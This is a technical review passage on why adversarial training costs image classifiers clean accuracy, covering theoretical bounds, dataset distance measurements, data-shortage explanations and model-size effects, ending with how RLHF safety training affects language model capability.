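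Wu, Huang and Zhang conclude that very large networks may not be necessary. They say that in practice, networks with about 1 million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10 and networks with 10 million to 100 million can robustly fit ImageNet. That depends on what counts as a robust fit, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust loss on CIFAR-10 was still improving at more than 300 million parameters. A weaker lower bound also doesn't prove that fewer parameters are enough for photographs, only that proving otherwise requires knowing more about how photographs are distributed.

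They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for models of any size. Packing more points into a bounded space forces some of them closer together, and a function that gives neighbors different labels has to be steep. With d = 40, n^(1/d) is 1.3 for n = 50,000 images and 1.6 for 50 million, so the effect is small unless the number of images is exponentially large in the dimension.

Bubeck and Sellke had called the link between their law and robust test error a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a start on it. They consider the robust gap, which is the average loss on attacked test images minus the average loss on attacked training images. If f has Lipschitz constant L and a mean squared error of R̂ on clean training images, an attack of size ε can raise its training loss to at most (√R̂ + Lε)². The test loss can't fall below the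 noise level, so

$$\text{robust gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

A smooth model that memorizes noisy labels must therefore do worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images. This resembles the overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured, although the theorem concerns squared error, not classification. The gap leads to a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, again of order n^(1/d). For models with low loss, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. The number of parameters appears in neither bound. According to the paper that proves the theorem, it would enter only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. These results therefore don't show that larger networks have better robust test accuracy.

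### How many parameters it takes to memorize robustly

Other researchers have studied how many parameters a network needs to memorize any set of n labeled points, and how many more it needs to give the correct answer everywhere in a ball around each point. This work makes no assumption about noise or the distribution of images. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express the size of the ball as ρ, its radius divided by half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the balls around those two points would touch.

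Memorizing the points alone takes only about √n parameters for a ReLU network, ignoring logarithms. Kim and colleagues prove that robust memorization costs no more than this if ρ is below 1/(5n√d). For CIFAR-10 that is less than one ten-millionth, so the free range is far too small to matter. Above it, the requirement grows with the ball. These are their lower and upper bounds with CIFAR-10's n and d, ignoring constants and logarithms:

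| ρ | Parameters needed, at least | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion |
| 0.9 | 7.6 million | 310 billion |

Most of the lower bound comes from the width of the first layer, which must have at least about ρ²d units when there are more points than dimensions. A narrow first layer discards some directions in the input, so two inputs that differ only in those directions produce the same output from that layer. Kim and colleagues place one point at the origin and points with a different label one unit along each axis. If the first layer is too narrow, some input in the origin's ball and some input in another point's ball differ only in a discarded direction. The network must then give both inputs the same label, so it misclassifies at least one of them. For CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least about 768 units.

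The upper figures are probably far from the true minimum. Bubeck and Sellke's method of storing every image needs only about 154 million numbers, though it isn't a standard ReLU network. The lower bounds apply to the hardest possible dataset. Photographs of the same class resemble each other, so a network may be able to cover many of them with one simple region and need fewer parameters.

Even so, the bounds imply that a network can be large enough to memorize the training images but too small to memorize the regions around them. The simple CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have been in this position, since it could fit clean training images but not attacked ones. Their wide network nearly fit both but still lost clean accuracy, so a shortage of parameters for memorizing the training set can't explain the remaining loss.

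## Would some cost remain however large the model?

Some cost may remain. If an attacker can alter the clues that make a classifier accurate without exceeding the budget, the classifier has to give up either accuracy or robustness, whatever its size. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this happens in an artificial task. Whether it happens with photographs is less clear. Images of different classes lie far apart in the usual datasets, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. But attacks within the usual budget sometimes change what a picture shows. This limits robust accuracy at any model size, but lowers clean accuracy only under some further conditions.

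### A task with a built-in conflict

In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a coin toss sets the label y to +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature x₁ matches the label with probability p, for example 95%. Each weak feature is a small number η times the label, plus noise with standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the label's sign only about 51% of the time, but their average has it more than 99% of the time.

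Now let an attacker change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite one. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. Against this attacker, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

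The proof takes four steps:

1. Let e_R be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is right, and e_W its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Its clean error is p·e_R + (1 − p)·e_W, which is at most δ.
2. Flip the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input of the opposite class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore gives the correct answer only as often as it makes a mistake on those unaltered inputs, which is e_W.
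3. By the same reasoning, it is correct with probability e_R on attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most p·e_W + (1 − p)·e_R.
4. Since p is at least 1/2, that sum is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error, which gives the bound.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap on robust accuracy is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 19%. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must be right on at least 80% of these, which it can do only by relying on the weak features. An attack makes the weak features misleading, so the classifier is then right on at most 20% of the inputs whose strong feature is correct. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have up to 76% robust accuracy, and one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

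The bound holds for every possible classifier, regardless of model size or the number of training examples. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training makes a linear classifier ignore the weak features entirely. Accuracy in the example then falls by almost 5 points, and no larger network could reduce this drop without giving up robustness.

To see whether real images behave this way, they trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely predict the digit, while adversarial training used only the strongly predictive ones. Adding weakly predictive pixels to an ordinary classifier raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. These results match those from the artificial task, but a linear classifier on two digits is much simpler than a deep network on photographs.

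Nakkiran objected that people classify photographs both accurately and robustly, so the two goals can't conflict in the photographs themselves. Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile clues that people ignore. In that case a robust network might match people and still be less accurate than an ordinary network. That could explain losing a few points of accuracy, but hardly 10, because a robust network that loses 10 points on CIFAR-10 is probably missing things that people can see.

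### Natural and boundary error

TRADES is based on splitting robust error into natural error (mistakes without an attack) and boundary error (correct answers that an attack can change). Adversarial training aims to minimize the sum, so it will raise natural error whenever doing so lowers boundary error by more, and that rise is the accuracy cost.

Zhang and colleagues give an even simpler task in which the rise is unavoidable. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, and every number lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label. These are the errors in both tasks, with p = 0.95 and 10,000 weak features in the first:

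| Task | Classifier | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features | Average of the weak features | About 0 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Strong and weak features | Strong feature alone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Stripes | Always correct without an attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stripes | Always answers "positive" | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Always answering "positive" gives the lowest possible robust error on the stripes, so the best robust classifier loses 50 points of clean accuracy.

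The stripes are an extreme case because the classes touch. For two images with different labels, what a classifier can achieve depends on the distance between them:

- If they are more than 2ε apart, no altered image is within the budget of both, and a classifier can be robust on both.
- If they are between ε and 2ε apart, some altered image is within the budget of both. A classifier can be robust on only one of them, but it can still label both correctly when nobody attacks.
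- If they are at most ε apart, each is an allowed alteration of the other. A classifier that is robust on one must get the other wrong even without an attack.

Only the closest pairs force a loss of clean accuracy.

### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, and for each test image, the nearest training image with a different label. Distances are in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the table gives the smallest distance found:

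| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few noisy images and some duplicates that carried two different labels. Restricted ImageNet has only nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, and its perturbation budget is about a third of the usual 4/255. Its distances would still exceed 2ε at the usual budget, but full ImageNet has many classes that look much more alike.

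They then proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. It gives an image the label of the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, so r would be 0.106. A change of up to 0.106 leaves an image within 0.106 of its own class and at least 0.106 from any other, so no other class is nearer. The usual budget of 0.031 is well within this limit.

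Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent to the task. Their argument requires the classes to be separated, and they note that the task used by Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its random noise is unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close.

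To show that ordinary networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, a WRN-40-10 was trained on the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. The network was therefore large enough to label almost all of them robustly, but because it was trained on them, the result doesn't show that any network can do this on new images.

They also found that better generalization recovers some of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, they trained on clean and attacked images together, then tried adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout narrowed the accuracy gap to ordinary training from 3.5 to 1.5 points and raised robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES at β = 3 only narrowed the gap from 8.3 to 7.4 points. These are single runs, with robustness measured by a 10-step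 PGD attack.

### Why the distances don't settle it

The distances were measured only between collected images, while the theorem's condition must hold for every image that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

The large distances between collected images are weaker evidence than they seem that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, because inputs sampled from the artificial task would also be far apart. Suppose someone draws 50,000 inputs from that task, with 10,000 weak features each. The ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature, and among 10,000 noisy features at least one will differ a lot. By a rough calculation, the smallest distance between inputs with different labels is about 4.4, more than 70 times the perturbation budget of 0.06. Yet no classifier can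 be both highly accurate and robust on this task. Photographs may not resemble the artificial task, but the distances between collected images can't show that.

The nearest-class classifier also requires knowing every image in each class. With only the training images, a developer could give each new image the label of the closest one. But a new photograph of a cat may be closer in pixel values to a training photograph of a dog than to any training photograph of a cat.

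The *No Free Robustness* theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that learning algorithms can fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. It concerns a family of artificial tasks, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. In every task, one feature gives the label directly, so a learning algorithm can easily find a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can alter that feature. The robust rule uses other features and differs from task to task. Any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the tasks. A larger model could represent the robust rule, but size alone would not help the algorithm find it.

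### Attacks that change what the image shows

Robust accuracy is measured against the original label, even if an attack changes what the image appears to show. If an attack within the budget makes a horse look like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is counted as wrong. A classifier that labels images by what they show therefore can't reach 100% robust accuracy, no matter how many parameters it has.

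The 727 invalid images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest how often this happens on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Out of 10,000 test images, that many would cap such a classifier's accuracy at about 92.7%. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same wrong choice as the network, as with a horse that had come to look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to recognize.

Their estimate of human accuracy is slightly lower, at 90.46%. The three human judges labeled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly on average. The estimate assumes that they would have got the other 7,371 right, which nobody checked. Two other details pull in opposite directions:

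- The judges did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the same images without the attack. They must therefore have mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of their errors have nothing to do with the attack.
- The attacks targeted the network, not the judges. Attacks designed to fool people might have fooled them more often, which would lower the cap.

A network can exceed this cap by giving the original label even when the image no longer shows it. The WRN-40-10 that trained on the test images presumably did this, since it reached 99.99% robust accuracy at almost the same budget.

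### When invalid images would also lower clean accuracy

A limit on robust accuracy does not necessarily lower clean accuracy. A classifier that labels an altered image of a horse "dog" can still label every unaltered horse and dog correctly. It loses clean accuracy only if training forces it to call the altered image a horse and this makes it mislabel real dogs.

A classifier of unlimited size that knows every image would have to give up accuracy for robustness only if, for example, a real dog photograph lay within the perturbation budget ε of a real horse photograph. Yang and colleagues found no such pair on CIFAR-10, where the nearest images with different labels are almost seven times ε apart. A trained network, however, has to generalize from its training images. If it learns that a picture with a dog's shape and fur is a horse, it may make more mistakes on new dogs, even ones whose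 pixel values are far from those of any horse.

Adversarial training seems to produce such pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that, after the 10-step attack used in training, looks like either a horse or a dog. They suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from tests. But this is one example, and they didn't measure how many training images become invalid or how much those images reduce clean accuracy. A larger network might memorize such exceptions without changing its answers for other images. If so, this part of the accuracy cost would shrink with size.

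### Excessive invariance

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks that are too robust. An ordinary adversarial example changes the network's answer but not the true label. They looked for the reverse, small changes that alter the true label but not the network's answer, which they call invariance adversarial examples.

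On MNIST, their program took a digit, found the most similar training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original toward it within the budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. They showed the results, mixed with unaltered digits, to 40 people, and counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The program's changes succeeded on 21% of digits with a budget of 0.3 and 37% with 0.4. The hand-made changes succeeded on 26% and 88%, respectively.

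These results show a gap in the argument from distances, which is based only on digits in the dataset. The closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, so by that argument a perfectly accurate and robust classifier should exist. But people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the altered images, which aren't in the dataset. A classifier that meets the formal definition of robustness at 0.3 has to mislabel the images in which the digit changed.

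More robust networks did worse on these images. On the digits that people read differently after changes within a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but robust accuracy is measured against the original labels, which were often wrong for the changed images.

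This problem barely affects clean accuracy. MNIST digits are centered and cleaned up, so the altered digits never appear among the test images. Some features also predict the label in the dataset without defining the digit. For example, an image with many bright pixels is fairly likely to be an 8, and that clue survives changes of up to 0.4. A network can rely on such clues and still score well on the test set. This may partly explain why adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' largest MNIST network by only 0.4 points. The same network might lose more on a dataset with more varied digits.

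### How large could the permanent part be?

Any permanent conflict between accuracy and robustness should grow with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget brings more images within reach of another class. Tsipras and colleagues found such growth in a CIFAR-10 ResNet, which lost 2.6 points of accuracy at 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255. But a larger budget is also harder for a small network to fit, so this pattern could come from either the task itself or limited capacity.

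The largest robust networks give a better idea of the limit at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 has clean accuracy about 2.5 points below that of an ordinary WRN-28-10, or perhaps 4 points below that of an ordinary network its own size. The permanent part of the cost can't exceed the whole, so it is probably no more than a few points at that network's robust accuracy of 73.71%. It could be larger at 85% or 90% robust accuracy, because the network's predictions would have to stay the same under attack on many more images that people find ambiguous.

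## Could too little data cause the cost, and could a larger model then make it worse?

Too little data can cause an accuracy cost, at least in problems simple enough to solve exactly. In those problems, a model large enough to be both accurate and robust still loses accuracy, because the training examples don't determine which of many possible functions to learn. In some theoretical cases, extra parameters make the model worse, but the clearest of these cases concern robust accuracy. Real networks trained on a fixed dataset have usually improved a little with size.

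### Robustness can take more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs for clean and for robust accuracy. In its task, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of d numbers, equal to y times an unknown vector θ* plus random noise. The entries of θ* are about 1 in size, and the noise is much larger, with a standard deviation σ that grows as d^(1/4). The learner estimates θ* by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results, then uses the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

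Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is +1 or −1, σ is 5 and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.25. The error rates are then roughly:

| Training examples | Clean error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | 53 |
| 2 | About 0 | 8 |
| 3 | About 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | About 0 | About 0 |

With one training example, the noise in the weights is five times as large as the correct weights. On a new input that noise mostly averages out, leaving a score of about 10,000 for the correct class. An attacker can make the noise add up instead by moving each number in the input by 0.25 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This lowers the score by a quarter of the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 10,200. With ten examples the weights are less noisy, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,800.

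For clean accuracy one example is enough in any dimension, as long as σ grows no faster than d^(1/4). For robust accuracy the number needed grows as ε²√d, so an input with 100 times as many numbers takes about 10 times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better:

1. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ* is some vector z. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of one class scatter around z and those of the other class around −z.
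2. If n is small compared with the noise, every entry of z is smaller than ε.
3. The attacker can then subtract z from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. Both classes now scatter around zero.
4. Nobody who has seen only those n examples can tell the classes apart, so no classifier beats a coin toss.

This argument doesn't depend on the classifier, so a larger one can't help. But the theorem covers only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how adversarial training on too few examples would affect clean accuracy.

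The need for more examples also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second task in which every input number is +1 or −1, as in one of Nakkiran's tasks. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a classifier that rounds each number first needs only one example. Building a rounding layer into a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network could already represent the rounding, so the improvement on MNIST came from a better design, not more capacity.

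They also trained networks on subsets of three image datasets. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy leveled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Correct extra data can raise the clean error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues directly connect a shortage of data to clean accuracy. They exclude the other causes by choosing a setting where the labels contain no noise, the altered inputs keep their correct labels, and the model can represent the true function, which is both accurate and robust. A trade-off can still appear in this setting when data is limited, but there is none with unlimited data.

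Their smallest example is a linear model with three weights. Suppose the true weights are 1 for the first input number, 0 for the second and anything for the third. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight and leaves the other two free. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to 0.

Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1, as a stand-in for an altered training image. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has moved toward the truth and the second away from it. If the second input number varies much more than the first, the mistake in the second weight matters more. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the two numbers, here 1 and 10. The clean error is λ₁ times the squared mistake in the first weight plus λ₂ times the squared mistake in the second:

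| Training | First weight | Second weight | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| With the extra input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| With the extra input and self-training | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True function | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For true weights θ₁ and θ₂, the extra input raises the clean error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) \;>\; \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

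A further input such as (1, −1, 0) would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. The harm therefore comes from having fewer examples than weights and using a rule that doesn't suit the data to choose among the remaining solutions. If all the input numbers varied equally and independently, the extra input could never raise the clean error.

Their other example is closer to what happens near an image. The true function is a staircase, and most inputs are at the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The smoothest curve through a few of these points is a straight line, which is correct on almost all inputs. Adding slightly shifted copies of the training inputs, with the same answers, forces the curve to be flat at each step in the training data. Beyond the last of those steps, the smoothest curve stays flat while the true staircase keeps rising, so the model is right around each training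 point but misses the overall trend.

### Why unlabeled data removes the harm

Raghunathan and colleagues also analyzed robust self-training, in which a standard model labels the extra inputs. Carmon and colleagues used this method on CIFAR-10.

In the linear setting, self-training finds the model that agrees most closely with the standard one on typical inputs, among all models that fit the training data and are unaffected by the attacker's changes. The unlabeled inputs show how much each input number varies, information the three-weight learner lacked. That learner could fit the extra input by changing either weight. Self-training mostly changes the first weight, which has little effect on typical answers.

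The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. The squared distance between two models is the average squared difference between their answers. The true function lies in the set of allowed models, and self-training picks the model in that set nearest to the standard model. The line from the standard model to the self-trained one meets the set at a right angle, so the squared distance from the standard model to the truth is the squared distance self-training moved plus the squared distance still left. In the example these are 0.91 and 0.09, which add up to the standard model's error of 1. Self-training can therefore never raise the clean error, and the self-trained model's robust error equals its clean error.

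The theorem assumes noiseless labels, a linear model and unlimited unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10, adding self-training with 500,000 unlabeled photographs to the method of Mądry and colleagues raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. A standard network trained on the same photographs had 96.4% clean accuracy, so the cost fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 but did not disappear. At small perturbation budgets, self-training did remove the cost, giving lower clean error than standard training at every training-set size.

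Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar conclusion by splitting robust error, much as TRADES does, into an accuracy part and a stability part that needs no labels. Stability alone is not enough for clean accuracy, though. In the comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, a method that used the photographs only to make the network's answers stable reached 83.2% clean accuracy, 4.1 points lower than adversarial training without the photographs.

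### When more data widens the gap

More labeled data doesn't always shrink the cost. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied how the difference in clean test loss between a robust and a standard linear classifier changes as the training set grows. Their loss just falls as the score for the correct class rises, and each weight is capped in size, say at 1.

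Both classifiers then set each input feature's weight using the average, over the training set, of the feature times the label. The standard classifier sets the weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of that average. The robust classifier does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise ignores the feature, because the attacker could cancel it out.

Take a single feature equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best possible average score is 1, and the gap between the two classifiers is:

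| Training examples | Gap at ε = 0.5 | Gap at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.5, the gap between the standard and robust classifiers widens and then closes as training examples are added. With one example, both are barely better than chance. The standard classifier then learns to use the feature sooner, because the robust one needs clearer evidence. Chen and colleagues proved that the gap follows this pattern whenever ε is smaller than the signal in every feature. If ε is only slightly smaller, the gap may not start to close until the training set is very large.

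At ε = 1.5 the attacker can completely reverse the feature, so the robust classifier learns to ignore it while the standard one learns to use it. The gap between them grows with every added example. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has the same kind of conflict, which neither more data nor a larger model can resolve.

A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020), tracked the robust model's own clean accuracy and found that more data could raise it, lower it, or do each in turn. Neither paper tests image networks. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error shrank steadily as they added labeled images, which is what a weak attacker and a large enough training set would produce. The small-dataset results of Tsipras and colleagues look like the earlier stage, because their robust model started out ahead and fell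 behind as the data grew.

### What extra parameters do when the data stay fixed

If the accuracy cost comes from having too many free weights for the data, we might expect adding weights to raise it. We can't test this with the three-weight example, because a linear model has one weight per input number, so adding a weight also changes the task.

Robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy late in adversarial training, is the clearest sign that networks have too little data for robustness. It has much less effect on clean accuracy. These are the accuracies that Rice and colleagues measured at the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and at the end of training:

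| Dataset and budget | Robust, best checkpoint (%) | Robust, end (%) | Clean, best checkpoint (%) | Clean, end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by about 7 or 8 points. Both fell in the ImageNet run, which continued training a published model, but its clean accuracy varied by about 14 points between the final epochs.

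When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of a WideResNet from 10 to 20 on the same CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.6 points at the end of training, so extra width did not have the same effect as extra training time. For the final models, robust accuracy rose with width, dipped, and then rose again from a width of about 5, a "double descent" pattern that also occurs in standard networks.

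Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found harm from extra parameters in a model they could solve exactly. The inputs are Gaussian, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the d input numbers plus noise. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, so training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer. The attacker may move an input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, and training minimizes the worst-case squared error on n examples. The formula holds in the limit where N, n and d all grow in fixed proportions, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 matched it closely. It has the form

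$$\text{robust error} \;=\; s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,s\,a + a^2$$

where s² is the squared error on unaltered inputs and a is how far the attacker can move the model's output. Hassani and Javanmard give a way to compute both from N/d, n/d, the noise and ε.

With almost no attack, the error is lowest when the number of parameters is unlimited. With an attack, extra parameters often hurt:

- With noiseless answers, three examples per input number and an attack of ε = 0.5 or less, robust error is lowest at a finite size, somewhat larger than the number of examples, and rises from there.
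- With ε = 0.1 and 100 or more examples per input number, robust error rises with every added parameter in at least one of their settings. A fairly small model can probably already learn the weighted sum there, so extra parameters only add sensitivity.
- With ε of 1 or more, robust error first rises with size, then peaks and falls, but it always stays above the error of a model that answers zero to everything.

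The strong attack is less alarming than it sounds because it can change the correct answer by as much as that answer typically varies, while the test still scores predictions against the old answer. With a noise variance of 0.5 and ε = 1, even the true function would have a robust error of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for always answering zero. The weak-attack results are more relevant to images.

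Their curves show only robust error, which could rise because clean error rises or because the output becomes more sensitive. They don't analyze how s² changes with size, so the result doesn't show that the accuracy cost grows. They also train to the minimum of the training loss, without early stopping, which is where Rice and colleagues saw the most damage in networks. The universal law doesn't contradict any of this. It implies that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many parameters, but as Hassani and Javanmard point out, a robust model may do better not to fit them.

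Deep networks don't necessarily suffer the same harm. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved that there are very large networks that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked inputs. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated, the data are clean enough and the attack is small enough. It constructs such networks but doesn't show that training would find them.

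### What a data shortage predicts for experiments

If a shortage of data is the main cause of the accuracy cost, adding data should reduce that cost for a model of fixed size, and adding parameters should do little if the amount of data stays the same. There is good evidence for the effect of data, since extra images sharply reduced the cost on CIFAR-10 for a network of one size.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Without extra training images, widening CIFAR-10 networks beyond a width of 10 improved clean accuracy only a little. In the AdvXL experiments, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H improved robust accuracy much more when the models had more data and longer training, but the gain in clean accuracy hardly changed.

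Larger models rarely harm clean accuracy. In the nearest case, the ImageNet100 experiment of Klabunde and colleagues, the wider network lost more accuracy than the narrower one at the largest budget, the reverse of the result on all of ImageNet. A data shortage would produce that reversal, but so might the experiment's shorter training.

A better test would repeat a matched comparison of small and large networks on nested subsets of one dataset, with the same number of training steps for each subset. The larger network should lose less accuracy on every subset if capacity is the limit, but its advantage should shrink or reverse as the subsets get smaller if data are the limit.

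## Do larger language models lose less capability to adversarial safety training?

Larger language models sometimes lose less capability to adversarial safety training, but there is less evidence for this than there is for image classifiers. In an early experiment, safety training lowered the test scores of small language models and modestly raised those of large ones. Later results are mixed. The choice of training method can affect capability loss much more than model size does.

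### Alignment taxes and bonuses

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat assistants at Anthropic in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their method worked like this:

1. Crowdworkers talk to a language model and see two possible responses at each turn. In some conversations they ask for help and pick the more helpful response. In others they try to provoke harmful responses and pick the more harmful one.
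2. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each response a score r, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

3. The assistant learns by trial and error to write responses with high scores, with a small penalty for drifting away from the model it started as.

This is not adversarial training in the strict sense. The crowdworkers attacked the models, but no algorithm searched for prompts that would fool the current model at each training step. Also, more than half of the comparisons were about helpfulness, not harm.

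Bai and colleagues measured the training's effect on general ability by averaging accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. They ran the tests zero-shot (the question alone) and few-shot (with some worked examples in the prompt). The small models got worse, which the paper calls an alignment tax. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models got better zero-shot, which it calls an alignment bonus, and stayed about the same few-shot. The pattern was the same on programming tests. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

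The bonus probably has little to do with resisting attacks. A raw language model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer, so training it to be helpful can raise its zero-shot score without teaching it anything else. The bonus disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, which also show a model what to do. In programming, adding examples to a raw model's prompt worked slightly better than the training did. The comparison is between raw models and models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't isolate how much capability is lost to the harmlessness training.

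Small models' capability loss from safety training may also be overestimated. Almost all of the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and small models write quite differently. Bai and colleagues found small models harder to train stably and noted that this mismatch might explain some of the loss. Small models might also lose more because they forget more than large models when they learn something new, as earlier researchers had reported.

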